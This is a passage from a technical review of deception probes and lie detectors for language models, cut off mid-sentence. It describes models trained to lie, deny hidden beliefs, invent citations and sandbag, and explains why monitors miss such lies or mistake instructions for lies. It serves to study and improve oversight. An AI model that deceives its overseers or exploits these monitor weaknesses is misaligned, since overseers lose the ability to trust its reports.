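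Probes can score alike without pointing in the same direction, and a steering test suggests that these five do not all point the same way. Bajwa and Poesio scaled three of the directions so that one unit of each covers the gap between the average honest and the average deceptive activation. They added each direction to the activations of an honest transcript and asked the model whether the assistant in the transcript was being deceptive. An effect of 1 means that the model's answer moved as far as it would have if the transcript had been deceptive.

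Both probes had a perfect AUROC on the held-out pairs, but adding two units of the averaged difference of means had an effect of 1.53, while adding two units of the averaged logistic regression direction had an effect of 0.13. Subtracting two units of the logistic regression direction had a larger effect of the same sign, 0.37. On AI Liar, the two directions shifted the model's answer in opposite ways, by less than 0.1. None of the directions changed the model's own replies much. On Roleplaying, another model's ratings of how deceptive the replies were stayed within 1.3 points of the unsteered average of 6.7 on a ten-point scale.

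### Many directions for one label

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, counted how many directions can predict whether a response is deceptive. They had models write persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions, then fitted logistic regression to the activation at the last token. Probes on 1.5-billion-parameter models performed at chance. Above 7 billion parameters, probes reached 70 to 80% accuracy, and probes on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for step-by-step reasoning exceeded 90%. Part of this trend may come from small models' weaker examples, since 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the largest's.

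Boxo and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to count the directions a probe could use. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from every stored activation, and fitted a new probe to what was left, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for the largest Qwen model and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

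The procedure can't show that these models have up to 100 separate representations of deception. In the toy case from the first section, lies averaged (3, 2) and honest answers (1, 1). Suppose logistic regression returns a probe that uses only the first number, because the second is noisier. After that number is removed, the averages still differ in the second, 2 against 1, so the procedure finds a second working probe even though the groups differ along a single line.

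If the researcher had removed the difference of means, (2, 1), both groups would have had the same average after one round. Logistic regression on those activations could then do no better than give every answer the same probability. The count therefore depends on both the model and how the probe is fitted.

The result does undermine the inference that one successful probe has found *the* deception direction. Many directions separate these labels, and a fitting method returning one of them doesn't make that one special. Some may have little to do with deception. An argument for a wrong option differs from an argument for a right one in its content and perhaps its style, so a probe for incorrect answers, like those in the previous section, would also separate them. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. A probe that worked on kinds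 of lies absent from its training data would be better evidence for a common direction.

### Different types of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on different types of lie. It counts a response as a lie if the response contradicts what the model consistently says when under no pressure. Some of the lies come from prompts, as when a model gives a wrong answer to a question about viruses because the user claims to be making a bioweapon. Others come from training, as when a model behaves as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary of the results, Apollo-type detectors and detectors that score a model's answers to follow-up questions performed near chance in many of these settings.

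Detectors far more flexible than linear probes have also failed to generalize, so the simplicity of linear probes may not fully explain their poor performance. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether the answer in a transcript was a lie. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but AUROC on new types stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

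Detectors generalized to lies that superficially resembled the ones they were trained on. Detectors trained on models denying that they could handle ASCII art did well on models deliberately playing bad chess, since both involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies did not help with roleplay, and detectors trained on other types of lie almost always missed sandbagging. More varied training data did not help either. If a fine-tuned model fails in this way, the restriction to a weighted sum is probably not the main problem with probes.

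In a July 2026 competition, nineteen teams tried to detect lies by models from three families. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, published the scores of the organisers' baseline methods. The best baseline probe had an average AUROC of 0.644, compared with 0.758 for a small language model that judged the transcript. The probe's scores ranged from 0.950 for one model on the easier of two datasets to 0.475 for another model on the same dataset. EleutherAI also tested five linear probes of its own on a wider collection of data. Each did worse than chance on at least one new dataset, reliably scoring lies lower than honest answers.

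EleutherAI's best entry without access to activations scored 0.926, and its entry with access scored 0.945. But much of the added information came from asking the model about its own answer. The entry with access used a probe only where the transcript involved tools and contained no claim that the judge could check.

These results may overstate how well the judge detects deception. Most of the competition's lies were factual claims, which a judge can check against its own knowledge. A weaker judge could not do that with a stronger model's claims about new research, and a model that misleads by leaving something out may make no false claim to check. People want probes for these cases, but the competition had few of them.

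### Why real examples are hard to get

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has the examples needed to solve this problem by training and testing probes on real deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Labelling a transcript as strategic deception therefore requires knowing what the model believes and wants, and they describe three obstacles to finding out.

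Some misleading behaviour is only a reflex. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, whatever its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would stop if she thought her opponent had seen her cards. Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing what the audience appears to believe and checking whether the behaviour changes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. A probe might detect deception like the poker player's and correctly not flag reflexes, but if the test set labelled both as deception, the unflagged reflexes would be counted as errors.

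The model may also be role-playing. Given a scene in which a secret service agent must hide a security breach from the president, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a dramatic passage in which the agent snaps to attention and shows no fear. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, would score the reply as dishonest, but it reads more like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. They raise the same doubt about the insider-trading scene in the original probe's tests. There the model is named Alpha and given an elaborate persona, so it may be treating the scene as an instruction to play a dishonest trader.

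Prompts can also change a model's beliefs. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Models given the MASK personas, by contrast, nearly always dropped them when told they could stop roleplaying. A simple consistency check would label Gemini's claim to be Qwen a lie because it contradicts what Gemini says in other conversations, but the claim may be an honest error.

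Researchers can sometimes tell that a response is deceptive from the model's written reasoning, which may include a stated intent to deceive. But if they take all their positive examples from such cases, they can't tell whether a probe detects deception or text about deceiving, and they will mislabel deception as honest whenever the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

Hopkins and colleagues ran into these difficulties. They first derived labels from signs such as the model changing its answer under pressure. When another model reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about 25% of them changed. Most of the changes concerned sycophancy, where a model that sides with the user may only be unsure of its answer.

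### Instructed lying as a stand-in

Probe builders can reply that they do not need examples of scheming, because telling a model to lie produces as many examples of lying as they want, with fairly reliable labels. Whether a model lies on instruction or for its own reasons, it has to represent the truth and then say something else. If both kinds of lying share that part of the computation, a probe trained on instructed lies will also detect the other kind. Smith and colleagues object that without real examples of scheming, nobody can check whether this has worked, but they do not claim that it will fail.

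As a partial check, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers give a bad behaviour in order to study it. One believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly at mathematics, and deny it when asked. To build each one, they described the secret behaviour in a system prompt, collected and lightly edited the model's responses, then trained the model on these responses without the prompt. The text therefore contained no instruction to lie when the models were tested.

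Two checks indicated that the models held the beliefs they denied. The models stated the beliefs in their reasoning, which the probes do not read, and the beliefs also affected tasks outside the training data. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model that believes the user is a woman writes the feminine "allée". Models with beliefs about the user's gender made the expected assumption in 60% of new cases with one base model and 78% with another.

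The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, with 0.5 as chance. A probe built to the original recipe had a median of 0.85 on instructed lies, but 0.52 on the trained lies. A second probe, which reads the model's activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues refitted the probes to each trained model, so the drops do not come from using an old probe on a changed model.

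Part of the fall came from a misplaced threshold, which had been set on ordinary responses. The original recipe's AUROC dropped less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still usually rank lies above honest answers. Moving the threshold would help, but finding the right place takes labelled examples of the lies in question. Moving it would not help much if false alarms had to stay rare. If the scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a recall of about 9% at a false positive rate of 1%.

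Training was not the only cause. Cooney and colleagues also gave the untrained models the original system prompts about the user's gender, so the models were again lying under instruction. The probe built with the original recipe still performed near chance. It had been trained on half-finished facts, and it did not transfer to a model concealing information, whether or not a prompt instructed the concealment. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same prompts, so in its case training does seem to be responsible.

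The reply therefore fails for the probe that most of this work relies on, and holds in part for a better one. The check is limited because all 13 models derive from two closely related Qwen models, and their lies began as responses to a prompt. Lies that arose in some other way during training could be easier or harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful as one of several auditing tools.

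### What an alarm is worth

Even a probe that kept its best published scores in use would raise mostly false alarms, because deceptive responses are presumably rare. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive and that the monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

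Of a million responses, 100 are deceptive, and the monitor flags 95 of those. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, or 9,999. Only 0.94% of the 10,094 alarms are correct. Checking every alarm would take about 500 hours at three minutes each.

A flagged response is still 94 times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random, and only about one unflagged response in 200,000 is deceptive. If recall were 9%, as estimated above for trained lies, fewer than one flagged response in 1,000 would be deceptive, and so would about one unflagged response in 10,900, compared with one in 10,000 overall.

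For half of its alarms to be correct at 95% recall, the monitor could flag only about one in 10,500 honest responses. Showing with 95% confidence that a probe meets this standard would take about 32,000 honest test responses, even if the probe flagged none of them. Current test sets are far smaller. Roleplaying has 371 honest answers, and AI Liar has so few that Bajwa and Poesio do not report recall on it at a 1% false positive rate.

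Running a second check on the flagged responses is more practical. Kramár and colleagues built a system that does this for cyberattack requests. If the second check flags 90% of the deceptive responses it receives and 1% of the honest ones, about 86 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46% of the alarms are correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag honest responses that discuss lying, many more false alarms will remain.

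Alarms about deception are also harder to check than alarms about cyberattack requests. A reviewer can usually tell from the text whether someone has asked for help with an attack. The argument for deception probes is strongest where the text shows no sign of deception, so reading it won't help a reviewer confirm or dismiss the alarm. The second check would have to use other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning, records of its tool use, or its behaviour when the operator reruns the case without the incentive to lie.

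## Tests that separate deception from its surface cues

A probe trained on instructed lies may have learned to detect the instruction, which is a surface cue, rather than the deception. The two always occur together in such data, so researchers can tell which one the probe's score tracks only by testing it on honest answers with the cue or deceptive answers without it. Ablation cannot replace these tests because it shows what the model uses, not what the score tracks.

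A probe that detects a surface cue instead of deception raises false alarms on honest answers that contain the cue and misses lies that lack it. The missed lies matter most to an operator who wants to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of honesty. However, honest answers that contain the cue are far easier to produce as test cases than lies that lack it, because nobody has to establish that the model meant to deceive.

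### Honest answers that look deceptive

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) built several sets of honest answers that look deceptive. They scored these answers with two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B, one on instructed pairs and one on the Roleplaying scenarios.

Some sets keep the format of the instructed pairs, in which the model completes a fact, but change the instruction so that a false completion would fool nobody. The others reuse deceptive replies from Roleplaying but give the model a harmless reason to produce them. In the recital set, for instance, the model is an actor playing a student with a fabricated excuse, and the user supplies the line about a grandmother's urgent surgery.

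| Honest test set | What the model does | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Completes a fact with the opposite of the truth, in an ironic tone | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | Gives a false completion because the game requires one | 87–100% |
| Recital | Speaks a supplied lie as an actor | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | Completes a fact as a 14th-century farmer would | 4% (instructed pairs), 96% (Roleplaying) |
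| Alien | Completes a fact as a visitor from another planet | below 36% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords a lie from a story | below 36% |
| Translation | Translates a lie from a story | below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play framing, false statements or text about deception, and do not distinguish a lie from an actor's line. Differences between the test sets narrow these explanations a little. False content alone does not set off the instructed-pairs probe, which flags only 4% of the peasant's completions, although the example completion includes the false claim that the human eye sees evil spirits. The alien set is a weaker test than it seems, because its example completion correctly names Russia as the largest country. Text about deception is not enough to set off either probe, even when it includes a complete lie and the speaker's motive for it, as the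 paraphrase and translation prompts do. The instructed-pairs probe may respond when the model itself produces a statement that it represents as false. That is a large part of lying, but lying also requires the aim of making someone believe the statement.

The original threshold was probably too low, which would raise the flag rate on every set. That cannot explain why the same probe flags 4% of one set and at least 87% of another.

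These false alarms may add little work for an operator. If 1% of honest traffic consists of irony, games and fiction, and the monitor flags 90% of it, the overall false positive rate rises by about 0.9 percentage points. That nearly doubles a rate of 1%, but a reviewer can usually see from the prompt that the user asked for a joke. Because the sets contain no deceptive answers, they don't measure how many lies the probes miss. Gupta and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other probes, training data or models.

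### Correct answers under an instruction to lie

Models sometimes answer correctly even when instructed to lie, and these cases provide another test. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) fitted probes to Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under system prompts that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly anyway.

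A probe that detects false answers should do worse on failed lies than on successful ones, but Kumar's probe did about equally well on both. On the 27-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.998 for the failed lies and 1.000 for the successful ones. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.999 and 0.998.

Kumar allows that the probe may detect an intent to deceive that the model then failed to carry out, or may detect only the prompt. Operators do not normally instruct their models to lie, so a probe that detects only the prompt would not fire in ordinary use, even when the model lied. Cooney and colleagues' near-chance results on trained lies are consistent with a probe of this kind. But their probe also failed on some prompted lies, so it had not learned to recognise every prompt to lie.

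### Perfect confounding of truth and instruction

Sometimes the training data make it impossible to tell what a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

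| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Score of a truth probe | Score of a prescribed-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | low | low |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | high | high |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | low | high |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | high | low |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where following the instruction means telling the truth. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every such trial, so training a probe to predict the prescribed answer would produce exactly the same probe. Even perfect accuracy on more ally trials cannot show which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

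The rival trials do separate the two. There the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so for any probe

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

On rival trials, a probe that scores 0.1 as a truth detector scores 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Such a probe has learned to detect the prescribed answer instead of the truth, but a researcher who saw only the 0.1 might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

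Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave every rival a false answer. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 across three training runs for the truth on rival trials. Probes fitted on truth labels from ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 in all three runs, so probes could still read the truth.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the bit it decodes differs from the model's answer. If the probe were fitted on ally trials and the threshold still fell between the two groups, the decoded bit would match the false answer on nearly every rival trial, so the monitor would miss nearly every lie.

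The probe fitted on both kinds of trial must score 1 above 0 for both allies and rivals. A weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role cannot do this, because the weight on the prescribed answer would have to be positive for allies and negative for rivals. The probe must therefore read something else, so it is not just the other probe with its sign reversed.

The probe may only be reading a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In one Gemma model, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 later, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models tested deceived reliably in this version. The better probe in the main comparison also had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so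 separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

When the truth and the prescribed answer match throughout a probe's training data, the probe may learn either one. In two models that gave every rival the same answer, probes fitted on ally trials still scored 0.815 and 0.969 when tested for the truth on rival trials. In the models where such probes failed at the final layer, probes at earlier layers could identify the truth.

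Probes such as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' predict which instruction the model received, not whether a statement is true. Jayabahu gave models an honest or a deceptive instruction and inserted ready-made responses that stated no value for the game's bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still told the two instructions apart, with AUROCs between 0.989 and 1.000, or between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the game episodes and the instruction wordings were held out. A probe can therefore do very well by this measure on data that contain no lies.

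When the model writes its own answers, some of them may disobey the instruction. The share of rival trials on which the labels "has a deceptive instruction" and "gave a false answer" agree is

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of rival trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the label for the instruction matched the label for whether the model lied on about 78.5% of trials. Only the 21.5% where the labels disagreed can distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so it produced no such trials. At 99% agreement, a researcher would need about 2,500 trials to expect 25 disagreements.

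Jayabahu also checked whether instruction probes could pick out the actual lies among answers given under the deceptive instruction. Only two of the five held-out wordings produced enough obedient and disobedient answers for a test. The AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080, so the probes did not consistently rank lies above other answers.

Researchers who compare prompts or models often fit a new probe for each condition, so a difference in scores may come from the probe rather than the model. Jayabahu tried 14 variants of the system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted for each variant scored between 0.080 and 1.000 for the truth on rival trials, while a single probe, fitted on a reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored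 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

Jayabahu recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions and reporting the results beside those of refitted probes. Cooney and colleagues refitted their probes to each trained model, so some of the drop they found could in principle come from refitting. But a frozen probe is not always better. Some directions that Jayabahu fitted on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

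### Negation, paraphrase and task format

Researchers were worried that truth probes depend on the form of a statement before most deception monitors existed. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that existing probes fail to generalise, with negation as one of their main examples. Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024, which Jayabahu compares to the ally game. A direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a component that changes sign under negation, and adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

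Later results conflict on whether negation affects linear probes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negating simple true-or-false statements had no effect on the probes' AUROC. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation causes probes to fail in medical question answering, as does a change in the source of the text, but a change in linguistic register mostly does not.

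*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tests whether probes respond to the meaning of "not" or only to the presence of the word. The test uses pairs of harmful and safe statements, many of which differ only by a negation. About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contain "not", so the word alone hardly predicts the label. A control set replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

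Sadiekh and colleagues train their probes without labels. Each statement appears once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and training pushes the probe towards confident scores that add up to one. They then compute a contradiction index by multiplying the "Yes" scores of the safe and harmful statements, multiplying their "No" scores, and adding the two products. If the "Yes" scores are 0.92 and 0.14 and the "No" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If both statements had high "Yes" scores, such as 0.85 and 0.88, the index would be about 0.77.

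In the larger of the 16 models, switching between negated and rephrased pairs changed the index by 0.073 on average, while removing the meaningful "not" changed it by 0.322. The probes were therefore responding largely to meaning. But the result offers only indirect support for deception probes, because the property probed was harmfulness and Sadiekh and colleagues included only models whose probes reached at least 62.5% accuracy in some group of layers.

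Paraphrasing can reduce a probe's performance much more. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an honesty direction on the original wording of TruthfulQA questions. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on that wording in all five architectures, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. Replacing individual words lowered it about as much as translating the question into another language and back, as one would expect if the direction depended on the exact wording. Cho and colleagues' correctness probe, by contrast, held up well on paraphrased answers, so each probe has to be tested for robustness to rewording.

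Task format raises the same problem as the ally game. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on deductive, inductive and abductive problems (abductive problems ask for the best explanation), taking each type from a different benchmark. The probe, trained on Qwen3-14B's activations, identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the probe had detected only format.

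The regression cannot support that conclusion. Each type of reasoning comes from one benchmark, so removing the differences between benchmarks also removes the average differences between types. A linear probe would then fall to chance even if the model represented the type of reasoning perfectly. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy is no evidence of such a representation. Researchers would need several benchmarks for each type, or the same problems in several formats, to test whether the representation exists.

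### Changing the benchmark

The fitting method affects how much a probe relies on features of particular benchmarks. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared two kinds of probe for unsafe prompts on nine models. One uses logistic regression at every layer, and the other uses the difference between the class averages. Both combine the scores from all layers.

Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.954 on held-out prompts from the seven benchmarks used in training, and class means had 0.911. When Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, both methods averaged 0.889. Class means did better than logistic regression on ToxicChat (0.877 against 0.799) but worse on DoNotAnswer (0.868 against 0.933).

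Sim and Park also measured the gap between the safe and unsafe averages, relative to the spread within each class. When they held out one of the three benchmarks they designated as hard, this gap fell from 2.80 in training to 0.85 for logistic regression, but only from 1.06 to 0.95 for class means. A likely reason is that logistic regression gives weight to anything that separates the training classes, including peculiarities of the training benchmarks.

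Using class means does not correct for a confounded dataset, however. If every deceptive example contains an instruction to lie, the instruction shifts the deceptive average too. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, neither kind of probe transferred well to Roleplaying.

### Whether better training data repair the fault

Defenders of probes can reply that these failures come from narrow training data, which researchers can widen. Kumar provides the best evidence for this. On the largest Gemma 3 model, a probe trained on plain text fell to chance when answers were written in new styles, such as slang or pirate speech. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested on four others: Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the largest model and 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter one.

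Unlike Gupta and colleagues' sarcastic test, Kumar's contains honest and deceptive answers in the same tone. It therefore shows that the probe can now tell the two apart when both are sarcastic, but not that honest sarcasm no longer triggers false alarms. The label still depends on the system prompt, so Kumar's repair removes style as a cue but not the instruction.

Kumar's probes also did not transfer between types of deception. On the largest model, a probe trained on instructed factual lies scored 0.460 on roleplay and 0.147 on the MASK honesty benchmark. Choosing a layer better suited to the new data did not help. By Jayabahu's argument, the information may still be there, since the reversed probe would score 0.853 on MASK, but one would need labelled examples of the new type to know to reverse it. Training on more types of lie may not solve this either, as it did not for Hopkins and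 colleagues' fine-tuned detectors.

Contrast pairs are another proposed fix, but if the pairs differ only in their instruction, like those behind the original probe, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explores this with prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, seven control pairs about non-deceptive behaviour, and 34 further pairs that vary the framing. According to Jayabahu, it attributes 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC to the choice of prompt pair, so pairing alone evidently does not determine what a probe learns.

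Fitting a probe on honest and deceptive contexts together worked in Jayabahu's game, and the probe generalized to new templates for the same inference, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.98 in later layers. However, this method requires labelled lies, which an operator may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

Pairing an honest and a deceptive answer to the same prompt would prevent a probe from using the instruction as a cue. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which argues that probes can catch deception that models do not put into words, includes a test of this kind. It keeps only questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then adds a hint that pushes the model towards another answer. One variant samples each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get both an honest and a deceptive answer, which yields 197 to 601 questions per model.

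The hint is then present in both members of a pair, so it cannot explain a difference in score. But it may have changed the model's belief about the answer, and if so, the answer labelled deceptive is sincere. *Telling FIBS* also asks the model whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key. If it would have answered differently, "yes" is false even if the hint changed its belief, but it is a lie only if the model knows what it would have answered.

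## What the angle between two directions shows

To find out whether a model uses the direction that a probe reads, several studies in 2026 measured the angle between that direction and a subspace the model uses at the same layer. Some concluded from an angle near 90 degrees that the probe had no connection to the model's computation. However, angles that large occur by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a probe that reads its target perfectly can also be nearly orthogonal to the subspace.

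### The angle expected by chance

In three dimensions, half of all random pairs of directions are more than 30 degrees away from a right angle. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are close to perpendicular. To see why, pick two unit vectors at random and choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is then the first coordinate of the second one. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is positive as often as negative, so its mean is zero and

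standard deviation of the cosine = 1/√d

Each activation vector in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 2,304 numbers. The cosine between two random directions therefore has a standard deviation of 1/48, or 0.021, and about 95% of random pairs lie within 2.4 degrees of a right angle. An angle of 84 degrees is only 6 degrees from a right angle, but its cosine is about 0.10, or about five standard deviations from zero. Fewer than one random pair in 500,000 has a cosine that far from zero. The connection may still be weak, because only about 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

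Used subspaces often have several dimensions, and two such subspaces have several angles between them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. A random unit vector has on average k/d of its squared length inside a fixed k-dimensional subspace, which gives a typical angle of

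arccos √(k/d)

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) use this formula in *When and How Long?* as the baseline for the roughly 88-degree angle they measured on calendar questions. In 2,304 dimensions, it gives 88.3 degrees for k = 2, 87.6 for k = 4, and 78.0 for k = 100, so an angle means little without the number of dimensions. The formula converts the root-mean-square cosine into an angle. The average angle is slightly larger, about 88.6 degrees for k = 2 and 88.0 for k = 4, which matters when an observed angle is within a degree of the chance value.

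These baselines assume that every direction is equally likely, which is rarely true of directions that come from data. Activations vary far more along some axes than others, so the differences between class averages in two unrelated datasets will both tend to lie along the high-variance axes. If the variances along the principal axes are v₁ to v_d, the standard deviation of the cosine between two such random directions is about 1/√D, where

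D = (v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²)

If D is 50 instead of 2,304, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.14, and two unrelated directions can be 75 degrees apart by chance. They would look strongly related under the usual baseline, which assumes D is 2,304. Researchers can avoid assuming a value for D by fitting probes to shuffled labels and measuring the angles between those probes.

### Why the probe and the used direction differ

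A least-squares probe has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹c

Here c lists the covariance of each activation number with the label, and Σ is the matrix of covariances among the activation numbers. With the penalty set to zero, the ridge formula in the first section is the same expression written along the principal axes. The expression has no term for the layers after the probe.

Those later layers determine how much each direction affects the output. Near any given activation, the gradient g lists how much the output changes per unit change in each activation number. A small push along a unit vector u changes the output in proportion to u · g, so the output is most sensitive to pushes along g. Fadnavis and colleagues argue that Σ⁻¹c and g point in the same direction only when the data and the network are aligned in a special way, and that nothing in the structure of deep networks requires this alignment.

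The two directions can differ, but sometimes there is a structural reason for them to match. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the activation, g · h, and the label is the output itself. Then c = Σg, so w = Σ⁻¹Σg = g, and with enough data the probe direction is exactly the direction the model uses. The same holds if the label is the output plus something unrelated to the activations. A probe for what the model is about to do may therefore align with the model's computation much better than a probe for a fact about the world.

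Fadnavis and colleagues tested their account by calculating the gradient for each calendar question in Gemma 2 2B. The main gradient directions lay 88.9 degrees from the probe and 85.3 degrees from the used subspace, the latter 2.3 degrees closer than the angle they expected by chance. The result goes the way they predicted, but the used subspace is still nearly perpendicular to the gradients that should explain where it lies. The gradients also spread over about 76 effective dimensions, while the used subspace has four.

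They also prove a bound on how much damage an ablation can do. If the output depends only on the used subspace and changes by at most L per unit of movement there, then

average squared change in output ≤ L²σ² × (sum of squared cosines of the principal angles)

This bound implies that ablating a nearly perpendicular subspace can do little damage. But it also assumes that activations have the same variance, σ², in every direction, and the variance of real activations differs greatly between directions. In Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues measured a variance of 25,570 along the top principal axis and 3.83 along the direction of their best ridge probe.

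When activations vary much more along some axes than others, the angle between two directions can fail to predict how much ablating one affects an output read from the other. Suppose a model's output is the activation's component along a direction with variance 10, and this direction is 89.1 degrees from the axis of greatest variance, a typical angle between random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The squared cosine is 1/4,096, so that axis, with variance 25,570, contributes 25,570/4,096, or 6.2, of the output's variance. Ablating it would remove 62% of that variance. Fadnavis and colleagues note that a perpendicular subspace can still affect the output through other pathways, and they use ablation to determine whether it does.

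### Weights that cancel noise

A similar problem arose in neuroscience, where many researchers read the weights of a classifier for brain recordings as a map of where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place.

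In the simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so it gives both sensors equally large weights, although the second contains none of the signal. In another example, two classes differ only in the average reading of the first sensor, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated. The best weights are (1, 2), twice as large on the sensor without the signal. With these weights, the correlation with the class is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone. The signal lies along (1, 0), so the best classifier points 63 degrees away from it.

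Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. A good filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, so it turns towards directions perpendicular to the strongest noise. For a single linear probe, the pattern is proportional to

Σw

A least-squares probe has weights Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance of the activations and c is their covariance with the label. Multiplying the weights by Σ gives the probe's pattern, which is c. If the label is yes or no, c points along the difference between the two class averages. The difference-of-means probe therefore points along the least-squares probe's pattern, and the angle between the two probes can be large even when both are fitted to the same signal in the same data.

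The same effect can make a perfect probe nearly perpendicular to the direction a model uses. Suppose that every activation is

h = s·a + n·b

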